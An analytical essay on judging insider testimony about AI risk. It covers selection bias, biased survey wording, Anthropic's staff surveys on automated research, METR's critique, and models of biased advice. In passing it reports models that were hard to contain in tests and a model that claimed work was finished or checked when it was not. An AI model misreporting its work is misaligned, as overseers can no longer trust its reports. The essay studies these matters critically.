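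These bounds assume that everyone answered truthfully. They also include extreme cases that other evidence may make unlikely, such as the assessor having found the only 30 worried people in the company. She can't rule that out without knowing how she found them, and if her report omits its recruitment methods, readers have no reason to prefer the middle of the range.

### The Axios report of November 2026

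In her Axios article of 24 November 2026, Mills relied on more than two dozen sources for her claim that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think the internal models are unsafe to release. The sources said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees also told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

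OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back models even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these statements, neither company denied that many employees are worried or said how many are, although the companies could find out more easily than a journalist could.

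Two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate exists. One resentful employee could not have produced the story alone, and some people have expressed similar worries under their own names. Mills points to Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the company's chief executive.

The count is weak evidence about the rest of the staff, as worst-case bounds show. Suppose, for illustration, that the two companies have 5,000 employees between them, and that all 25 sources work there and share the worry. The true share of worried employees could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. The real lower bound might be even smaller, because some sources worked elsewhere and not all of them may have shared the worry. It would also help to know how many people Mills approached. If 25 of the first 30 employees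 she called were worried, that would suggest widespread concern, but 25 out of 500 would not. She could have published how many people she approached, and how many sources came from each company, without much danger to anyone in a workforce of thousands.

Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) collected politicians' reactions, including a post by Senator Brian Schatz that called the alarm "nearly universal". He may have meant the public and experts as well as company staff, but as a description of the staff, the phrase goes far beyond what the article can support. Representative Greg Casar wanted Americans to hear from the employees directly. That would let people question them, but those who agreed to appear would again be a selected group.

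### The poll of "AI workers"

A percentage has the same weakness as "many" if readers do not know who answered, though it can look more reliable. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% fear of losing equity.

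"AI workers" could mean researchers who train the most advanced models, programmers who add a chatbot to a bank's website, or marketing staff at a start-up. Mousicos's headline and opening summary name no employers and give no sample size. If most of the respondents worked at small firms that use other companies' models, an assessor could learn almost nothing about OpenAI or Anthropic from the poll. How respondents were recruited also matters, because people who have kept quiet at work have more reason to finish a questionnaire about it.

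The question was also broader than the headline, covering concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an engineer who didn't object to an exaggerated sales demonstration would count among the 82%. The poll does support the idea that fear for money and career keeps people quiet, because respondents chose those reasons themselves. Risk assessments should not cite it as the share of frontier company staff who are hiding safety problems.

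Surveys of AI researchers need the same care. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK) reports that most of the nearly 4,000 researchers in another survey were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with extinction. Both findings could be true, since someone can want a slowdown because of fraud or job losses. But neither can stand in for the views of a particular company's employees, because AI researchers include many academics and staff of ordinary firms.

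### How one interview study recruited

Field and colleagues explained much better where their 25 participants came from. They found seven by searching the academic literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", which both refer to AI that improves AI. They recruited eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. The researchers asked for people who had thought deeply about the subject, might have a different angle or might disagree with the person recommending them.

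These details help readers see how the sample might be biased. Researchers who have published on recursive self-improvement are more likely than most to think it important, even if they think it is overrated. Some of the contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, who are probably more worried than average. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 named the automation of AI research as a leading risk, but that share may well be too high for AI researchers in general.

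Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than people from frontier companies. Their sample included nine academics and 11 current or former frontier staff, and a different balance between the two groups could have changed the overall result. An assessor who wants to know what company staff think should look at the 11 separately, though they are too few for a precise estimate.

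### Better ways to choose interviewees

The best way to estimate how common a concern is among staff is to invite people at random from a complete list. If an assessor drew 50 names from a staff of 1,000, interviewed all of them and found 30 worried, the true share would probably be between about 46% and 74%. Without random selection, the same 50 interviews would only narrow the share to between 3% and 98%. The random range is narrower because chance decides who is invited, and the likely size of chance errors is known. Random invitation also gives sources some cover, since an employee seen talking to the assessor may just have had her name drawn.

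Only the company has the complete list of names, so it has to cooperate, but the assessor should draw the sample herself. If she invites 50 people, 25 accept, and 15 of those are worried, then between 30% and 80% of the people she invited are worried, even before allowing for sampling error. Shorter interviews and stronger promises of confidentiality may persuade more of the reluctant ones to take part. They are worth the trouble because each extra interview with someone she invited narrows that range, while an interview with a volunteer she did not invite does not.

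Quotas by team prevent small teams from being missed by chance. A random sample of 50 from 1,000 staff has about a 7% chance of including nobody from a 50-person testing team. The assessor could instead interview ten testers and 40 other employees, chosen at random within each group, and weight the answers by group size. Suppose eight of the ten testers and eight of the 40 others are worried. That is 32% of her interviewees, but the weighted estimate for the company is 23%. The 80% among the testers is the more important finding. She should not publish a separate figure for a team of four, because the manager could guess who had said what.

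Assessors should also look for people who are not worried, as Field and colleagues did when they asked for names of people who might disagree. Such a person may know why a test was cancelled, or may confirm the cancellation and think it harmless. Either answer helps the assessor understand the event, but deliberately adding unworried people does not correct a prevalence estimate. If an assessor finds one for every worried person, half her interviewees will be unworried because she chose them that way. A recommended critic may also be a friend of the person who suggested him, or share the same circle of friends.

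The easiest remedy is to report refusals. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. Readers can therefore calculate that even if all 51 had agreed with a statement, agreement among those invited could have been as low as 55%. Assessors who rely on insiders can likewise publish how many people they invited, who chose them, how many accepted, how many they quote and how many sources approached them first. None of this requires naming anyone, and assessors who leave it out should not use words such as "many" or "most" about a company's staff.

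## How fear, loyalty and question wording change the answers

Even if an assessor chooses interviewees at random and all of them take part, they may not say what they think. People tend to give answers that colleagues, employers or interviewers will approve of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. This bias can distort an estimate as badly as a skewed sample can, and an assessor can't detect it from refusal rates.

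### Pleasing the employer or the interviewer

The direction of the bias depends on who is listening. An employee who fills in a company questionnaire may want to sound reassuring, because she knows her manager would rather not delay a launch. If she talks to an outsider who has spent a year studying AI catastrophes, she may want to sound worried, because seeming unconcerned would make her look careless. She can do either without lying, since most people have mixed opinions about AI risk and she can start with the ones her listener will like.

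Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried. If the company asks them all, and a quarter of the worried ones play down their concern, it will count 30 worried researchers. If a worried outsider asks the same 100 people, and a quarter of the other 60 exaggerate their concern, she will count 55. Everyone answered both times, so the difference cannot be due to who took part. The interviews for the 2024 State Department report were more exposed to exaggeration, and the staff surveys in developers' risk reports are more exposed to reassurance.

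Fear can also make a statement vaguer. An engineer who saw a manager cancel a test may tell an assessor that testing "could be more thorough". This is true and unlikely to get him into trouble, but the assessor records an opinion about testing instead of a report that a test was cancelled. She may do better to ask when he last saw someone shorten or cancel a test, because a vague answer to that would be noticeably evasive.

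Loyal staff at an AI company may want its model to look both impressive and harmless, so on the same form they may overstate how much it speeds up their work and understate how close it is to doing their jobs. Anthropic asked about both in a survey of 16 of its staff in early 2026.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reaches it, the company must show how it has dealt with the risk that the model will pursue its own goals. Anthropic had used automated research tasks to show that its models fell short of the threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them to be ruled out this way. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision therefore rested "primarily on an internal survey" of staff, and that the case was "more tenuous than for any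 previous model".

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to the software around the model could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company contacted all five individually, and says each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

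Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives only the result after these conversations: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR saw the questionnaire, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) objects most strongly to the choice of answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 2% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

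The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic called the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that a "yes" would help to trigger, and said at the top that the results would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. METR did not object to telling staff this, but thought it might make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. The key question was also in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who did expect to see them had to start by disagreeing with whoever wrote the form. METR rated these problems as minor, and they would be easy to fix.

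METR also considered the individual follow-ups a minor problem, because an employee may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of what people said.

The follow-ups could have biased the result even without any pressure. Anthropic had a fair reason to check contradictory answers, but it checked only people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose 20 of 100 staff believe a model meets the threshold, and a quarter of all staff misread the question and tick the wrong box. The company receives 35 yes answers, 15 intended and 20 mistaken. If it talks to all 35 people and corrects every mistake, it counts 15 yes answers instead of the true 20, because nobody spoke to the five people who ticked "no" by mistake.

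Anthropic could have avoided this by also talking to some of the 11 who answered "unlikely". Their other answers might have been just as surprising. Participants estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, and Anthropic does not say how the person who estimated 700% answered the question about replacement.

One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the company had still counted a missing answer as a "no". METR proposed the more accurate summary that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic had also asked staff about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software and then left that word out of its risk report, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR expected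 the company to correct both points and prepared a second version of its review reflecting the corrections, but it advises readers to use the first, which assesses the report as originally written.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate to show it. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this criticism but did not use it, and removed nothing from the text.

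Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, did not expect the model to be dangerous either, but he saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey. Nobody has shown that any of the 16 gave in to this pressure. But they knew what the survey was for, and the company could evidently connect answers to names, since it wrote to five of them. It could have asked an outside organisation to collect the answers and follow up.

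### How much 16 answers can show

Even at face value, "none of 16" is compatible with a sizeable minority of technical staff believing that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, and a share q of all its technical staff would have said yes, the probability that none of the 16 said yes would be (1 − q)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when q is about 17%, so the usual 95% upper bound on q is about 17%. Leaving out the person who never directly answered raises the bound to 18%. If that person meant yes, the bound is 26%. Anthropic would have needed about 300 answers, all of them "no", to lower the bound to 1%.

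Anthropic did not choose the participants at random. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of its models, but this time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs. It explains that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model cannot judge it well. Both points are reasonable. Readers would need to know how long each participant had used Opus 4.6, and METR asked the company to describe this in future. The risk report does say that some of the experience was with versions before the final one.

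The 17% is a bound on how many people hold an opinion and doesn't directly measure how likely that opinion is to be right. If all staff put the chance of replacement at 40%, all 16 would tick "unlikely", and the survey would look just as reassuring as if they had all put it at 1%.

Colleagues can also share the same mistake. Suppose an employee has a 90% chance of answering "no" if the model falls short of the threshold, and a 70% chance if the model meets it. One "no" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, in favour of the model falling short. Sixteen independent "no" answers would have a combined ratio of 1.29¹⁶, or more than 50, which is strong evidence. But if all 16 employees had formed their view in the same internal discussion, their answers together would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. They shared an employer, a set of tools and probably many conversations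 about the model, so the real ratio is somewhere between the two.

Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yes answers would count as a warning. It wrote that it would broadly expect a model above the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its internal domains. Five out of 16 is nearly a third, which some people would call many. If the company had set a limit of three before sending out the form, the first answers would have exceeded it, and five reassuring conversations would not have been enough to settle the question.

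### Anthropic's later surveys

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic said in the system card that it suspected these numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue" but had not held one this time. This was better than the February report because readers could see the original answers and tell that the predicted drop was the company's guess.

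The two surveys are also too small to tell us much about change. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 5 of 16 staff (31%) thought replacement was at least as likely as not before the follow-ups. In the Mythos Preview survey, 5 of 18 (28%) thought so, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. The participants or the wording may have differed. Chance could also hide a large rise, since the 95% range is roughly 11% to 59% for the first survey and 10% to 53% for the second.

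Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The average answer was about four times. The company estimated that the model had sped up its research overall by a factor of less than two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

Anthropic also used staff testimony to help explain why its models had recently been improving faster than before, which could have meant that AI was speeding up AI research. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it had identified, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support publicly because the details were sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. The answers may have been biased, because researchers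 like to take credit for their own ideas and because these answers suited their employer.

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic gave no count of staff opinions. It relied most on its experience of using the model every day, which it illustrated with mistakes from a sample of 886 uses. In 16 of them, the model had reported work as finished or checked when it was not. Readers can judge such examples for themselves, which they can't do with a survey answer. But the company picked them to show where the model falls short of a human researcher, so they cannot show how close it comes at its best. Anthropic also used internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. These combine direct estimates of productivity with data on usage and output, and the company keeps most of them private for competitive reasons.

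According to a news story carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk from automated research as low and said that AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure of this conclusion than before because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that the company scored its models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview got 54.8%, Mythos 5 got 50.3%, and a newer model that Anthropic uses only internally got 62.8%. Employees' loyalty influences a test score less than it influences an opinion, but someone still has to decide which score would mean that a model could take over the researchers' work.

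### When sincere people are wrong

METR had another serious objection to the survey of 16, that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. It based this on a randomised trial its researchers had run the year before. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

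The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed AI had cut it by 20%.

These people had no employer to reassure and nothing to fear from an honest answer, so a promise of anonymity would not have corrected their answers. The researchers found the error only because they measured the time as well as asking about it.

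The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports results from a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and the trial therefore lost some of the work where AI helped most. This selection effect made the second trial a poor guide to how much faster developers had become.

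For staff surveys, the slowdown matters less than the gap of nearly 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured. The gap may be smaller at Anthropic, whose staff use AI all day and have had more practice at judging it. Still, the median productivity gain of 100% reported in the survey of 16 is not a measurement. Anthropic's previous survey, of heavy users of an older model, had the same median.

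The developers overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same with Opus 4.6, their answer that it could not replace a researcher would be more reassuring than it looks. But Anthropic also asked them to forecast what three months of engineering could get out of a model that was new to them. METR was especially sceptical of this part, and a trial of how well people judge their past speed cannot show whether such a forecast would be too high or too low.

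Anthropic found a similar tendency to overrate AI when it checked what people said about Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, people made several claims that the model had produced a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that people had underrated.

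### Whether anonymity makes answers more accurate

Sources who expect trouble may speak more freely if nobody can identify them. Ong and Weiss (2000) tested this on students who had cheated in *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions*. When the students answered anonymously, 74% admitted cheating. When the researchers knew their identities but promised confidentiality, 25% did. Most assessors offer sources confidentiality rather than anonymity, so they may be missing many admissions. The study is most relevant when employees would have to admit to something they did themselves, such as signing off a test they had not run. They have less reason to hide a manager's mistake, although they may fear the manager.

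Anonymous answers can contain more admissions and still be less accurate. *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies that asked college students questions whose answers the researchers could check. Anonymity sometimes led the students to admit to more embarrassing things, but it consistently made their answers less accurate. The students also took less care over the questions, presumably because nobody could hold them accountable for their answers.

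Anonymity can produce more reports without making each one more credible. Suppose that an employee who has seen a skipped test has a 25% chance of reporting it in a confidential interview, and that an employee who hasn't has a 5% chance of reporting one by mistake. The likelihood ratio of a report is 5. If anonymity raises the first figure to 74% and carelessness raises the second to 15%, the ratio is still about 5. The assessor will hear of far more skipped tests, but she should believe each report about as much as before. Silence becomes more informative, because an employee who has seen a skipped test now stays silent only 26% of the time, down from 75%. However, the assessor can't ask an anonymous writer for details such as the date. She could use an anonymous form to find out what to look for, and confidential interviews to get the details.

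The bias that anonymity is meant to remove is often modest. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, combined the results of 30 years of list experiments, which let people reveal something sensitive without saying it outright. Half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, the sensitive statement must be true of about 30% of people. When Blair and colleagues compared these estimates with people's answers to direct questions, the difference was typically less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects it was close to zero.

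By that measure, dishonest answers distort insider testimony less than selection can. But most of the experiments surveyed members of the public about subjects such as prejudice and vote buying, with no employer involved. Blair and colleagues expect the bias to be larger when respondents have a particular person or group in mind, think that person or group could learn their answer, believe they know which answer is wanted, and expect to be punished for giving the wrong one. The first three conditions probably held for Anthropic's 16 staff, but it is much less clear that any of them expected to be punished for answering "yes".

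### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed another way to protect respondents in *Randomized Response* (1965). An assessor who wants to know how many staff think a model is unsafe to release gives each person a spinner that only they can see. It lands on "I think the model is unsafe to release" with probability p, and otherwise on "I do not think the model is unsafe to release". They answer yes or no to whether the statement is true of them without saying which one they got, so neither the assessor nor their employer can tell from a "yes" whether they think the model is unsafe.

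The assessor can still estimate the share of staff who hold the view, because she knows p. If that share is π, then a proportion πp of staff get the first statement and truthfully say yes, and a proportion (1 − π)(1 − p) get the second one and truthfully say yes. The total share of yes answers is

s = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p).

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (s + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

Suppose she sets p at 0.75 and 40% of the 400 people she surveys say yes. Her estimate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%. If p were 0.5, the two statements would be equally likely, so the answers would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

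The protection is partial. With p at 0.75, a person who thinks the model is unsafe is three times as likely to say yes as a person who does not. If a manager saw a "yes" from an employee he had thought 20% likely to be worried, he should raise that estimate to 43%. With p at 0.9, a worried employee is nine times as likely to say yes as an unworried one, and the manager should raise his estimate to 69%, so a nervous employee has good reason to prefer the lower p.

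The price of this protection is less precise results. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors, is

√(s(1 − s) / n) / (2p − 1),

where n is the number of respondents. For 16 people, with p at 0.75 and half of them saying yes, the top line is 0.125 and the bottom line is 0.5, which gives a standard error of 25 percentage points. The estimate is 50%, but the usual 95% range runs from about 1% to 99%. The method can even produce impossible answers. If none of the 16 thought the model was unsafe, about four would still say yes because of the spinner. There is a 40% chance that only three or fewer would, and the formula would then put the share of worried staff below zero.

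Whether randomised response is worth using depends on how many people are asked and how much bias it removes. Suppose that half the staff are worried and that direct questions are biased by 10 points, the upper end of what Blair and colleagues typically found. With 16 people, a direct question has a standard error of 12.5 points. With the bias included, its typical error is about 16 points, compared with 25 for randomised response. With 400 people, the typical error is about 10 points for a direct question, nearly all of it bias, and 5 for randomised response. Randomised response becomes more accurate above 75 people, or above 300 if the bias is only 5 points.

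Randomised response could therefore work in a survey of a whole company if staff understand the spinner and trust it. For a group of 16, the assessor should have someone who does not work for the company ask directly, in neutral words and with a full range of percentages to choose from. She should also publish the first answers alongside any corrections.

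## Sources who want to change policy

An employee who wants the assessment to reach a particular conclusion introduces advocacy bias, even if he speaks freely and believes what he says. Randomised response does not correct this bias, although it can reassure employees who are afraid to answer honestly.

### What a source may want

Many sources hope to prevent harm. A researcher who thinks his company is building something dangerous, and that the assessment could lead to a law, may describe the worst test result in detail and forget to mention nine good ones, so his testimony will overstate the risk. A colleague who also wants to prevent harm, but thinks regulation would let China take the lead in AI, may play down the bad result.

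Someone who lost an argument at work may want an outsider to reopen it. A safety researcher whose manager refused her more computing power has a reason to call the company's safety tests inadequate, while an engineer whose launch the safety team delayed might call the same tests excessive. Each will probably exaggerate most about the decision they fought over, so the researcher's account of a different subject, such as the company's security, may be as reliable as anyone's.

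Owning shares in the company can bias an employee's account of its risks in either direction. He gains if investors think the company is safe, so he may understate its failures. He also gains if they think its models are powerful, so he may overstate what the models can do, including the dangerous things. A source who has moved to a rival, or owns shares in one, has a reason to make the company look careless.

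People who resign in protest have to explain the decision to their families, their next employer and themselves, which may lead them to remember the company as worse than it was. Employees who have the same worries but stay may come to believe that the company is doing as well as anyone could, because they have to justify staying.

One person can have several of these interests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he also wrote that agreements between US companies to slow down had become more viable, so he had a policy in mind. He had a resignation to justify and still owned shares in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. The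 shares gave him a reason to go easier on OpenAI, but he made the same accusation against both companies. An assessor learns more by comparing each claim with each interest than by deciding whether the person is biased overall.

Interviewers have interests too. A journalist needs a story, a company that surveys its own staff usually wants to release the model, and an outside evaluator may need the company's permission to come back. One person who co-wrote the 2024 Gladstone report left to campaign for AI legislation. An interviewer who wants an alarming result can get one from honest sources by asking them only about failures.

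### How much an interested source can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much a listener can learn from a biased expert. It describes what economists call cheap talk, in which the expert can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. Only the expert knows the exact truth, and both know that he would like the listener to believe something slightly different. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert will then reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies.

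Suppose the risk from a model is a number between 0 and 1, and before the interview every value is equally likely. The source knows the number and wants the assessor's estimate to be 0.1 above it. If the assessor believed any figure the source gave, he would add 0.1 to the truth. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on. No exact figure is credible, because he always has a reason to add more than she subtracts.

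He can still credibly tell her whether the risk is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). Her best estimate is the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the true risk is 0.2, he wants her to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he says "low". When the true risk is 0.35, he wants her to believe 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he says "high". At exactly 0.3, he wants her to believe 0.4, which is halfway between her two estimates, so he doesn't care which word he uses. He never gains by lying about which side of 0.3 the risk is on, so she can believe him.

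The cut has to be at 0.3 because the source must be indifferent there. For a bias of b, this requires each range to be 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.4 longer in this example. Two ranges of length x and x + 0.4 add up to 1 if x is 0.3. Three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 unless x is negative, so a third message is impossible. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general rule, which is that a source can send N different credible messages only if

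b < 1 / (2N(N − 1)).

Two messages therefore require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24. A source with a bias above 1/4 would always prefer to say "high", so the assessor learns nothing from hearing it.

In the example, the source might say that the risk is 0.62 or 0.91. The assessor should treat both as "high" and estimate 0.65 either way, since a source who says 0.91 could equally well have said 0.62. She would do better to ask him what he saw, since another decimal place or a confidence interval would not help.

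"Low" also gives her more information than "high". Before the interview her best estimate was 0.5. "High" raises it by 0.15 and leaves a range 0.7 wide, while "low" reduces it by 0.35 and leaves a range only 0.3 wide. Reassurance from an alarmed source is therefore much better evidence than another warning from him. The reverse is true of a source who wants the estimate 0.1 too low, perhaps because he owns shares. The cut is then at 0.7, and "high" should raise her estimate to 0.85.

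Interviewing both sources helps, provided that each thinks he is the only one. If both say "low", the risk is below 0.3, and if both say "high", it is above 0.7. If the alarmed source says "high" and the shareholder says "low", it is between 0.3 and 0.7. Her typical error is about 0.29 before any interview, 0.18 after one and 0.10 after both. If the sources know about each other, each may exaggerate more to cancel the other out, and this calculation no longer holds.

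Coxon's interview with Axios contains a real example of reassurance from an alarmed source. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". If he had seen a skipped test, he would have had strong reason to mention it, so the remark is good evidence that he saw none. It is weaker evidence that no tests were skipped, since he had been at the company for four months and worked on the early training of models, not on safety testing.

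### Where the model is too pessimistic

The source in Crawford and Sobel's model cares about neither honesty nor reputation, and real people tend to be more honest. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which people revealed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, as the model predicts, but often revealed more than it allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also put eight AI models in the source's role. These mostly reported the true number plus their own bias, so a listener who knew the bias could have subtracted it to recover the truth.

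If an insider exaggerates by a steady amount, his exact figures are useful. The assessor could ask him to rate several models or past incidents, including some whose seriousness she already knows, to see how far he overshoots. This works only while he doesn't realise she is correcting for it. She also needs to know his bias, which she usually has to guess.

Uncertainty about a source's bias matters less when he says the risk is low. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a version of Morgan and Stocken's model in which the listener does not know whether the source is biased. An unbiased source can reveal the exact value if it is low enough, because a campaigner would not want to imitate him. The listener can therefore believe the figure. If an unbiased source gives a high figure, she can't tell him from a campaigner.

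Blume and colleagues also discuss a model by Olszewski in which some sources always tell the truth, the others want to seem honest, and the listener has some information of her own. If that wish is strong enough, every source reveals everything. The model roughly fits an insider who expects to speak to the same assessor again and knows that she has seen some of the company's records. It doesn't fit an insider who writes a single unsigned letter, because he has no reputation to lose.

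### Opposed sources who can prove what they say

The prospects are much better when sources have proof. In a second family of models, people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, for instance because they would have to produce a document. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, and Paul Milgrom's review *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) calls them persuasion games.

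Suppose that the risk at different AI companies is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each company has records proving its own level. If the assessor gives every silent company an estimate of 0.5, all those below 0.5 will publish. The silent ones now average 0.75, so those between 0.5 and 0.75 will publish too. This continues until only the riskiest company has nothing to gain from publishing, and the assessor can treat silence as an admission of high risk. This only works if she knows that the records exist and that the company has no other reason to keep them secret. AI companies often have such a reason, since some test results would help attackers or competitors.

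In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a less shrewd listener can still reach the right conclusion if the parties know the facts, can prove them and have sufficiently opposed interests. Suppose a company says a test lasted four weeks and a former employee says it lasted one. If the assessor leans towards the wrong answer, one of them would benefit from correcting her and can use the test log to do so, so she doesn't need to work out anyone's motives. But if both sides would be happy with the same wrong answer, neither will correct it.

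AI companies come closest to these conditions in court. In a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, Musk's side obtained the private journals of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, through legal discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of publishing selected snippets and argues that the surrounding text changes their meaning. Neither side is neutral, but both have the journals and a strong reason to show what the other left out.

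A confidential interview rarely works like that. The employee may know the facts but usually can't take documents with him, and showing one might reveal who he is. The company has the documents but often doesn't know exactly what he has alleged. Competing companies have reason to expose each other, but they don't see each other's internal tests.

A worried researcher seeking regulation and a sales department seeking customers may both want people to believe that a new model is extraordinarily capable. If both tell an assessor that it is, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their agreement that the company's monitoring has gaps would be far more convincing, because the sales department has a strong incentive to deny it.

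### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

If statements are unreliable because people can make them without losing anything, perhaps an assessor should give more weight to those that required a sacrifice. This is reasonable as long as an insincere person would not have made the same sacrifice. Suppose that resigning in protest brings a researcher fame and job offers worth $500,000. Giving up $2 million to resign makes sense only if he also cares about something besides those benefits, but someone with no convictions might give up $100,000 to get them.

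Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024, risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Futurism, the agreement forbade departing staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts his shares at about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

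Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had never used the clause. This hardly affects Kokotajlo's credibility, because the evidence of his sincerity is the loss he expected when he refused.

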